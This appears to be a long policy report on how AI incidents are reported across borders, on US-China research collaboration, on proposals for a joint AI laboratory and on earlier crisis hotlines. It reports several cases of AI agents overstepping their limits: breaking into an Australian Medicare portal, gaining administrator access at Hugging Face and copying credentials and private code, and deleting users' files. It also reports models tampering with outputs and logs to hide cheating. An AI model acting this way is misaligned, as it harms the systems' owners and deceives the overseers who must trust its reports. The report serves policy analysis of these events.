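OpenAI's explanation about the wiki may be sincere, since the industry had no agreed rule for such cases. But a company with no rule to follow can easily persuade itself that an embarrassing event is not serious enough to report.

Governments have reputations to protect as well. On 18 September a member of the Australian minister's staff asked whether OpenAI planned to announce the breach. The agency's security chief replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so an announcement would have risked little except the government's control of the story. When victims ask for silence, other countries with the same weakness can miss a warning.

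The lack of a known contact abroad caused less delay than the other causes. Kwon said OpenAI's staff saw a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Albanese called the way the company notified his government "unacceptable" and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A public inbox was a poor choice, but it accounts for only about a day and a half of the delay, the time before anyone read the message. The lack of a contact would matter far more in an emergency that was still under way. It is probably the easiest of the five causes to remove, because a government can publish a phone number that somebody answers at night.

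### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules for disclosure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six earlier cases, the earliest from October 2025. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including ones where it may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

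This puts the loosest deadline on the cases most likely to have a victim. A model that hides a mistake in a spreadsheet could appear in a public report within a week or so, while a break-in at a foreign ministry could go unreported indefinitely. Kwon's promise in October to notify affected parties even without all the facts partly closes that gap, but it is voluntary, and he did not say within how many hours they would be notified.

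The framework is still more specific than anything the industry had before. OpenAI says it hopes other developers will adopt similar standards, and it is working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

### Four legal clocks

Laws could replace these voluntary deadlines with binding ones. The European Union and California already require developers of advanced models to report incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. China's deadlines are much shorter, but they come from general cybersecurity rules that apply to whoever runs the affected network.

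| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? | Notice to another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025. The code is voluntary | Not required outside the EU. Permitted where a confidentiality agreement exists |
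| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if danger is imminent | Yes, since January 2026 | Not required. The state may inform the federal government |
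| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A state office for AI oversight | No, from January 2027 | Not required |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Attacks, flaws or failures that damage networks or data beyond set levels | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Yes, since November 2025 | Not required. Other rules restrict sending details of unpublished flaws abroad |

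The EU row covers only the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The American and European reporting deadlines count only from when the developer learns of an incident. If they had applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 58 days after the breach. The European code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August, after 60 days, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, after 70. Even New York's deadline would have cut the delay by less than a third. China's four-hour deadline would not have helped,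 because it applies to the network's operator, Services Australia, which had not noticed the breach.

The reports would also have gone to authorities in New York state, the EU or California instead of the Australian government. None of these laws requires a developer to warn a foreign victim, or the authority that receives a report to pass it on. SB 53 lists permitted recipients, including the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but foreign governments are not on the list. The US government could forward a report through its own channels, such as the line it has agreed to set up with China, but no one is required to ask it to.

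California also exempts the reports from public records requests, and companies may redact what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's emergency office will publish a report on the incidents reported to it, but only from 2027. Foreign officials who read it will learn something about trends, but probably long after a warning about any particular incident could have been useful.

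European law is the most open of the four to sharing information abroad. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects its confidentiality. Such agreements would be a modest and fairly quick way to get incident reports to countries like Canada or Kenya. China's rules, by contrast, forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished software flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese company that wanted to explain to an American hospital how an agent broke in might therefore have to leave out the details of the flaw, which would be the most useful part.

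### One attack in Sacramento and Brussels

Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a reportable incident depends on how "incident" is defined. The attack hurt nobody, but OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters, took passwords and keys for live systems, and copied four private collections of code.

Whether SB 53 requires a report depends mainly on casualties. The law covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The attack was far below these levels. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according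 to Mission Local.

The law requires one kind of incident to be reported even if no one is harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Two weeks after Snow spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its models had sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide that they were cheating. A lawyer could argue that this qualifies, since the tests were meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the tampering would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and Snow's answer suggests that the state would not be easy to persuade of that.

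Under the European code, a developer has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whether or not anyone is injured. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it may not have been required to. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and lawyers can dispute whether European duties extend to a model that nobody in Europe can buy, though the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in public use.

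So OpenAI did not have to report the incident in California, its home state, but the same facts fit an EU category with a five-day reporting deadline. Each threshold has a rationale. California assigned the reports to an office that handles earthquakes and wildfires, which needs to hear about disasters. The EU wants to supervise the models, so early evidence that one can escape is more useful to it. But a foreign government relying on California for news of AI accidents would not have learned of the most serious one of the summer.

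### The OECD's common vocabulary

The OECD has tried to give countries shared definitions of AI incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. By these definitions, the agents getting onto the internet on 26 May was a hazard, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July was an incident.

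The OECD's incident monitor applies the same distinction to news reports. In July 2026, developers complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes this as an incident because users had suffered direct harm. Ten months earlier, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had warned about models that deliberately mislead people. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classes that as a hazard because there was a credible risk but no reported harm.

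An AI system writes these explanations, and the OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views or those of its members. The entries are good enough for counting incidents and spotting trends, but a minister would want a person to assess an entry before acting on it.

Since 2025 the OECD has also offered a common reporting format with 29 items, including the harm, the people affected, the model and the task it was doing. If Japan and Canada both used it, an analyst could compare their reports without first working out what each country means by "serious". Countries can adjust the format to fit their own laws, which makes it easier to adopt but can make their reports harder to compare.

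The format does not require anyone to report, and it sets no deadline. Its definition of an incident is also too broad to determine which events need an urgent warning, because it covers both a deleted database and an attack on a power grid. The format would work better as a shared template for reports that a law already requires.

### Whether to widen the duty

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those of 2026. He thinks expanding the laws would be more durable than OpenAI's framework. OpenAI said in September that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

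A duty to report could also remove the disadvantage of disclosing an incident first, because when all developers have to report, a report is weaker evidence that any one company is careless. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations". Companies often support a rule in principle and then resist its details, so their support will carry more weight once they have seen a draft.

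Supporters would also extend the duty to near-misses. OpenAI had three warnings in the six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board. A legal duty to report such an event would have forced somebody senior to read about it and decide how to classify it. That internal review might be as useful as anything the regulator did with the report.

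Opponents worry that serious reports would get lost among trivial ones. OpenAI's review covers billions of runs, and if only one run in a million contained something reportable, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports. Most would describe an agent that tried to get past an access restriction and gave up, and a small office could easily miss the one about a power grid. Short deadlines make this worse, because a company with 72 hours to file will report its suspicions before it has had time to rule out the harmless ones.

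The worry about candour seems to me more serious. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that never looks for incidents never has to report them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed its old records. A less diligent developer with an identical breach would have missed no deadline. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53's penalties reach $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI says it spends on two days of its review. A company that cares only about cost could comply most cheaply by searching less. Staff may also write less down if any internal message about a strange result could become evidence that the company had "discovered" something.

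Lawmakers can deal with much of this without dropping the duty to report. They could require developers to keep records of what their agents do outside the company and search them regularly, so that developers couldn't use ignorance as an excuse. They could also bar the use of near-miss reports in lawsuits, while still penalizing a company that knows of a victim and says nothing.

Noise is also a much smaller problem for notices to victims than for reports to a regulator. OpenAI's warnings to more than 100 organisations would be a heavy load for one office, but most of those organisations presumably received only one or a few. A low threshold therefore makes sense for short notices to the owners of affected systems, and a higher one for full reports to the regulator. The October guidance from the three American agencies already describes the events that could trigger a short notice, but following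 it is voluntary.

Australia may be the first country to write such a rule in response to an AI break-in. The government plans to introduce a bill on AI safety standards before the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's met none of these requirements. A single report can't easily be both timely and complete, as OpenAI showed by waiting four weeks for better information. The bill would do more good if it required two reports, a short one within a day or so of the first credible suspicion and a full one when the company has finished its inquiry. It would also have to bind companies with no office in Australia, which would probably require help from their home governments.

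## How much AI research crosses borders, and what restricts it

Researchers in different countries can study AI risks together without waiting for a company to report an incident. Their work is easier to count than warnings or test results because papers list their authors' institutions. American and Chinese researchers have written tens of thousands of AI papers together, but by most counts their collaboration peaked in 2019.

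### How joint papers can rise while their share falls

Suppose two countries each publish 100 AI papers in a year, including 20 joint papers that count for both. Some years later, one publishes 150 and the other 600, with 30 joint papers.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 20 | 30 |
| Share of the first country's papers | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the second country's papers | 20% | 5% |
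| Collaboration intensity | 20% | 10% |

Joint papers have risen by half, but a minister in the second country could truthfully say that collaboration has collapsed. The last row shows a compromise measure used in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. It divides the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' output, which in the later year is the square root of 150 × 600, or 300. ASPI also gives less weight to joint papers that include authors from other countries.

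China's figures follow the same pattern. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, counted Chinese papers in all fields in Elsevier's Scopus database. Between 2018 and 2025, the total rose from about 604,000 to 1.31 million, and papers without a foreign co-author rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. Papers with a foreign co-author therefore grew from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18%. Wagner reports that total output grew 54%, but her counts imply 117%.

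### Counts of AI papers

In an early count, Stanford HAI found 9,660 joint US-China AI papers in 2021, compared with 3,560 for Britain and China, the next most productive pair. The US-China figure was slightly below its 2019 peak. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), which uses data from Georgetown University, puts the US-China total for a decade at more than 46,000.

In the most recent large study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in another database, Web of Science. They describe 2017 to 2021 as the peak of collaboration and the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation", with one cluster of countries around China and another around the United States. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) had already found signs of two clusters in older data by comparing the links between countries with those expected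 by chance. For 2017 to 2021, it found that the United States had significant links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and allies.

The decline in international collaboration appears at the leading conferences as well as in journals. A decline in journals alone might not matter much, because they publish a lot of minor work. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 106,622 full-length papers from 13 of these conferences between 2000 and mid-2024, and links a falling international share in machine learning to less collaboration between the United States and China.

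Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (July 2025) named China as the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the EU. China can still be the largest partner while the partnership shrinks, because it started so far ahead of the others.

Combining figures from different databases is risky, and a trend within one database is much better evidence. The NSF, the American government's science funding agency, counted only 12,642 American AI articles in 2022 (NSF, 2024), while Stanford HAI counted 9,660 joint American-Chinese papers in 2021. Dividing the second figure by the first would give the misleading result that about three quarters of American AI research had a Chinese co-author. The two organisations evidently define AI differently, and they may also divide the credit for joint papers differently.

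### Counts of safety papers

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found about 45,000 papers on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 30% of them had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. ETO used a broad definition of AI safety and a machine learning model to select the papers. It left out work published only in Chinese, so the Chinese share may be too low.

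ETO's shares don't show who worked with whom. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner in co-authoring American safety papers and kept that position. However, their complete data end in 2022, and most of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

The order changes in narrower parts of the field. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined research on bias in AI and found that the United States had 29 joint papers with Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. About 22% of the Chinese papers in the sample had an American co-author, compared with 37% of the British ones. The Global South hardly appeared in the co-authorship network.

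Fewer joint papers could mean worse research. Wagner reports that between 2018 and 2022 China's internationally co-written papers received about 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average number of citations for their field and year. China's papers without foreign co-authors only reached the average around 2024. Part of the gap may exist because stronger researchers find foreign partners more easily.

### What growth explains

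China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 4.90% in 2000 to 35.91% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.56% to 12.01%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Chinese researchers who once had to look abroad for specialists can now often find them in China. China's growth in AI research would have reduced the share of papers written jointly across borders even without government restrictions.

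ASPI, which covers 74 critical technologies and more than seven million papers, finds that the weighted volume of US-China work has fallen since 2019. Growth in research within China would not obviously cause that drop. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but in only slightly more than a quarter by the time of ASPI's analysis. Over the same period, China's foreign collaboration continued to grow, and it worked more with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

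Wagner found that the international share of Chinese papers fell less in fields with military uses than in other fields. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and similar fields, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. She was testing whether security policy caused the decline, in which case the fields with military uses should have had the largest falls. She concludes that researchers kept their most valuable partnerships and adapted to the new rules.

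This is good evidence against a general decline in cross-border collaboration in sensitive fields. It is weaker evidence about collaboration with the United States, because Wagner's figures would not change if a computer scientist replaced an American partner with one in Pakistan. She makes no causal claim, and she divides fields by military use only coarsely.

Wagner also found signs that researchers had changed their wording. After 2018, Chinese-affiliated computer science papers used fewer security-related terms in their titles and abstracts, while such terms became more common worldwide. Her sample is small and preliminary, but if the finding holds, keyword searches like ASPI's could miss some of the joint work that governments worry about most.

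### What the rules forbid and what people fear

Under American law, a professor who explains controlled technology to a Chinese student on a temporary visa has exported it to China. This is called a deemed export and may require a licence. Fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish is exempt, so two universities can usually write an ordinary safety paper together. The exemption is of little use when the experiment needs a company's unreleased model. The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 applied the same principle even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. None of the publication studies isolates the effect of these rules, and much of the work the rules prevent would have been done inside companies and never published.

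Conditions on public funding affect more academics. American agencies require applicants to disclose their foreign ties, and a 2022 law bars people in certain foreign talent programmes from federal research funding. The clearest figures come from two American allies. ASPI reports that Australian Research Council funding for projects with collaborators in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. In Britain, the national funding agency's spending on joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Yet British collaboration with China only levelled off from 2021. Researchers were probably finishing older projects or using other money, so the full effect of the cuts may not have appeared yet.

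The US-China science agreement has a limited effect on joint research. The two governments first signed it in 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024, in a narrower form that covers basic research but excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. According to ASPI, the new text also drops provisions that encouraged ties beyond government channels. But university researchers never needed the agreement to write papers together, and the decline in joint papers had begun five years before the renewal. The change mainly affects government laboratories, though it is also a sign to everyone else that Washington will not promote joint work on AI.

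Fear of prosecution is harder to measure. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to catch spies and trade-secret thieves, but at first it mainly prosecuted academics who had not properly disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Some members of Congress want to revive it. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, says in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. He has seen very few US-China collaborations, if any. The databases contain thousands, so his experience can't be typical of the whole field, but it may reflect what young professors in the United States now dare to start.

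Visa rules keep some research partners from meeting. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's armed forces. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but its data leave out talent in China, so they don't show how the visa rules affected Chinese applicants.

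China requires organisations to undergo a security assessment before they send abroad any data that the state classes as important. A joint study of how people misuse chatbots could need one if it used Chinese customers' conversations. Stanford HAI counts 77 measures in East Asia and the Pacific up to 2024 that require organisations to keep data in the country, against 3 in North America, but it does not give a separate figure for China.

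There is less evidence on travel restrictions. According to *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, China reportedly stopped two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta. Because that case concerned a takeover, it provides little evidence of how often the state keeps AI scientists from attending conferences.

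### Four days at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, said in a handbook published on 23 March 2026 that it would refuse papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that included Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. No law required this restriction, which resulted from a legal mistake.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped funding travel to it. CAST also said it would not count papers accepted there as achievements when it assesses researchers, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) in Global Times,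 a Chinese state-run newspaper.

NeurIPS apologised the same day and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. It had meant to apply only a narrower list, which it said was aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The American export blacklist restricts what companies may sell to Huawei, but it does not forbid a conference from publishing Huawei's research.

The Chinese response lasted much longer than the four-day ban, and in April CAST was still refusing to credit NeurIPS papers. A Chinese scientist who has helped to run the conference's reviewing told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, for fear of looking "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. A researcher in Beijing could therefore lose a year of contact with foreign colleagues because of an overcautious lawyer in California and a Chinese official's decision to protest.

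The dispute also makes the effect of such a boycott unusually easy to measure. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS. This year's conference runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. If the share of papers from Chinese universities falls sharply at NeurIPS but holds steady at other leading conferences, the boycott will be the likely cause.

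### Rented computers

A joint experiment also needs chips. Until this autumn, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this rental business made several South-East Asian countries leading importers of AI chips.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is about the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres must also find out who owns their customers, and those that already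 provide this much computing have 90 days to get a licence.

Most academic safety experiments use far fewer chips than the threshold. If researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua rented 64 of these chips to test a new safeguard, they would use less than a tenth of it. A joint project to train a large model from scratch could easily exceed it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence when someone uses rented computing to train models for Chinese entities. Whether a project needs a licence may therefore depend on who receives the model as well as who runs the computer.

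Lawyers describe the restricted customers differently. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to companies based in China or with a parent there, while Jones Day refers to "entities", which could include universities. A cautious data centre might turn away the Stanford and Tsinghua team because it is unsure whether the rule covers universities. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing as a service fell outside export law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. After this reversal, university lawyers are likely to read the new rule broadly, as the lawyers for NeurIPS read the sanctions.

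Singapore is a natural place for a shared laboratory because it belongs to the International Network and has hosted American and Chinese safety researchers together. But suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, unless the chips are for an American company that meets reporting requirements. Washington could therefore delay such a laboratory by holding up chip licences, even if it didn't restrict who could work there.

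### Secrets that no law protects

Companies used to be an important channel for joint research. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, a design that lets developers train much deeper models. Bucknall and colleagues call this work the best-known example of American and Chinese cooperation in the AI software industry. The team published its results, and developers everywhere used them.

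The leading companies now publish much less than they used to. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, only five were collaborations between companies and universities. A developer that hides its training methods from other American laboratories will not share them with Chinese ones, even where export law allows it. If Congress repealed every restriction, outside researchers would still need the owner's consent to study an unreleased model.

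The causes therefore differ between ordinary AI research and work on frontier models. For published research, growth within China probably explains most of the fall in the share of joint papers, while funding conditions, visas and fear are the most likely reasons that the amount of work with Americans has fallen. The pandemic may have contributed, since it interrupted travel soon after the peak. For frontier models, company secrecy is an obstacle before export rules are, because researchers need the owner's permission before they have anything to export.

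### What governments and companies fund together

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up in July 2025, is probably the largest international fund devoted to making AI systems do what people intend. It began with £15 million from a group that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million, and some also receive computing time. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

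These projects are too recent to judge by their results. The arrangement is promising because companies pay for work that they don't control and that competitors can read. It also avoids most of the legal problems, since the researchers can publish and many of them don't need access to a secret model. But the sum is modest. Britain alone spent four times as much in 2016 on joint projects with China across all fields. The project also has no announced Chinese funder, so it does more for cooperation among friendly countries than between rivals.

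Researchers from rival countries have agreed on what safety research to do, but not on who should pay for it. The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a conference in April 2025, sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It assigns no work and has no budget, but a funder could use it as a ready-made call for proposals. The Alignment Project and China's National Natural Science Foundation could each pay their own researchers to work on the same three or four topics without sending money abroad.

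Existing work between Americans and Chinese is on a smaller scale. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* mentions a glossary of AI terms by Brookings and Tsinghua and a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai. A glossary could help officials who disagree about what "AI incident" means.

The European Union began piloting its Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE has no central campus and is meant to pool computing, data and researchers across member states. It mainly helps scientists use AI, for example to find new drugs or materials, and safety is a minor part of its work.

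### A CERN for AI

Some people want governments to build a joint AI laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford its machines alone. Members pay according to their national income. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

Proposals for an AI version of CERN have little in common except the name. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described an "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers large computers and access to advanced models. In the same year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that a single international facility build the most advanced AI and that its members ban such work everywhere else. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory that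 would build its own trustworthy models. It put the cost at €30 to €35 billion over the first three years, mostly for computing. The laboratory's yearly spending would be roughly ten times CERN's.

Supporters argue that public researchers can't study the largest models without computers of this size, and that an institution with no product to sell would have less reason to cut corners. They also hope that scientists working together every day would build trust between their governments, as many believe CERN did during the Cold War.

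A shared AI laboratory would need more secrecy than CERN. CERN can publish everything because findings such as the mass of a particle can't be used to do much harm. An AI laboratory's main product would be model weights, which a thief could copy onto a few disks. The usual proposal is an outer laboratory that publishes safety methods and an inner one where vetted staff handle dangerous models. The members would still have to decide whose citizens may enter the inner laboratory, which is the existing dispute over whether to share only with allies or also with China.

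A public AI laboratory would also have to compete with private companies, none of which was building a better particle collider in 1954. It would start years behind OpenAI and Google and would have to compete with their salaries. Ho and colleagues recognised that their project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them. If the laboratory did catch up, it would add a competitor at the frontier, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues more competitors make disaster more likely. Only the monopoly avoids adding a competitor, and it would require the United States and China to close down their own companies' most advanced work. Neither government has said anything in 2026 to suggest that it would do so.

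Critics also expect delays. Bucknall and colleagues point out that ITER, the fusion project whose members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, is nine years behind schedule. An AI laboratory should be faster to build because it could buy standard chips instead of having to invent its machines. But slow decisions would hurt it more, because chips left unused for two years while a committee agrees on a site would no longer be among the best.

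A small safety laboratory is the easiest version to defend. It could study models with open weights, which are only months behind the frontier, and publish nearly everything. With 500 H100 chips it would stay below November's limit on remote computing, so Chinese researchers could probably take part as long as their institutions were not on the export blacklist. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $15 million, less than the Alignment Project has already raised. The laboratory could not examine the unreleased agents that caused the worst incidents of 2026 unless their developers chose to give it access.

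## What earlier hotlines and warning systems achieved

Supporters of a joint AI laboratory cite CERN as a precedent, while people who want governments to warn each other about AI accidents usually cite the Washington-Moscow hotline or the treaties on nuclear accidents and epidemics. Sceptics cite some of the same systems, along with American calls to Beijing that nobody answered.

| System | Who reports | Trigger | Speed | How the recipient can check | Record in a crisis |
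|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline (1963) | Either leader, by choice | An emergency, not defined further | Minutes to send, often hours to draft | Its own ships, satellites and spies | Calmed some fears in 1967, but also carried a threat |
| Convention on nuclear accidents (1986) | The state responsible for the facility | A release that could cross a border and affect another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Its own radiation monitors | No state admitted to a release in 2017 |
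| International Health Regulations (2005) | The state where the outbreak occurs | At least two of four criteria, such as a significant risk of international spread | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask questions | WHO first heard of COVID-19 by other routes |
| Computer emergency teams (since 1988) | Any team, usually by choice | The team's own judgement | Minutes to days | Its own network records | Frequent exchange, but weaker between rivals |
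| US-China crisis lines (since 1998) | Either side, by choice | A crisis, loosely defined | Hours, days or never | Depends on the event | Several calls refused or unanswered |

Only the convention and the health regulations oblige a state to report, and neither sets a penalty for staying silent.

### The hotline in June 1967

On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which went into service ten weeks later. Miller (2020) describes the deal as their first arms control agreement. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that the talks had stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how badly the leaders needed a faster connection. The two governments chose a teletype, which prints written messages, because they feared that a telephone would lead to outbursts, hasty decisions and mistranslations.

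Historians know of 11 episodes during the Cold War in which either side used the line. Scholars can easily consult the messages from only one, the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages between 5 and 10 June 1967.

The exchange most like an AI incident notice took place on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Other American ships hurried to help, and Soviet commanders could have concluded that they were joining the war. Johnson used the hotline to assure Kosygin that they were not, according to KSL. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the message on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

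Moscow could also check what Johnson told it. Two days earlier he had complained that the Soviet press was accusing American forces of taking part in the fighting. The Soviet government asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had attacked Egypt, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped.

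On other days the hotline was less helpful. Neither side used it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done the most good. Kosygin's first message, on 5 June, was so vague that Simon and Simon suspect the Soviet leadership had drafted it before the fighting began, perhaps to gain time for its Arab allies. On 10 June he threatened military action unless Israel stopped. Johnson did not respond with a threat, and the crisis eased after six messages in little more than three hours. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed American officials rather than to the hotline.

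The line was also faster than the diplomats. On 6 June one of Johnson's replies reached Moscow 43 minutes after the two countries' ambassadors in New York had started negotiating on the same subject. On 10 June the Soviets sent an intelligence officer to lunch with an American official to find out how Washington might react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had exchanged their messages before he could report back. Leaders who write to each other directly can easily move faster than the people who know the details.

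Later presidents used the line during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the 1973 Yom Kippur War and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Was there really a red telephone hotline during the Cold War* finds no evidence that the line ever averted a nuclear disaster. That is a fair reading of the record, though historians could hardly prove that a message had prevented a war.

In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They agreed to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk, so a country had to report them even if it did not know whose they were. This duty to report is probably the closest legal precedent for an AI incident channel, and it survived decades of hostility.

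A government can receive a notice and still fail to pass it on to the people who need it. Before launching a research rocket in January 1995, Norway notified Russia, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

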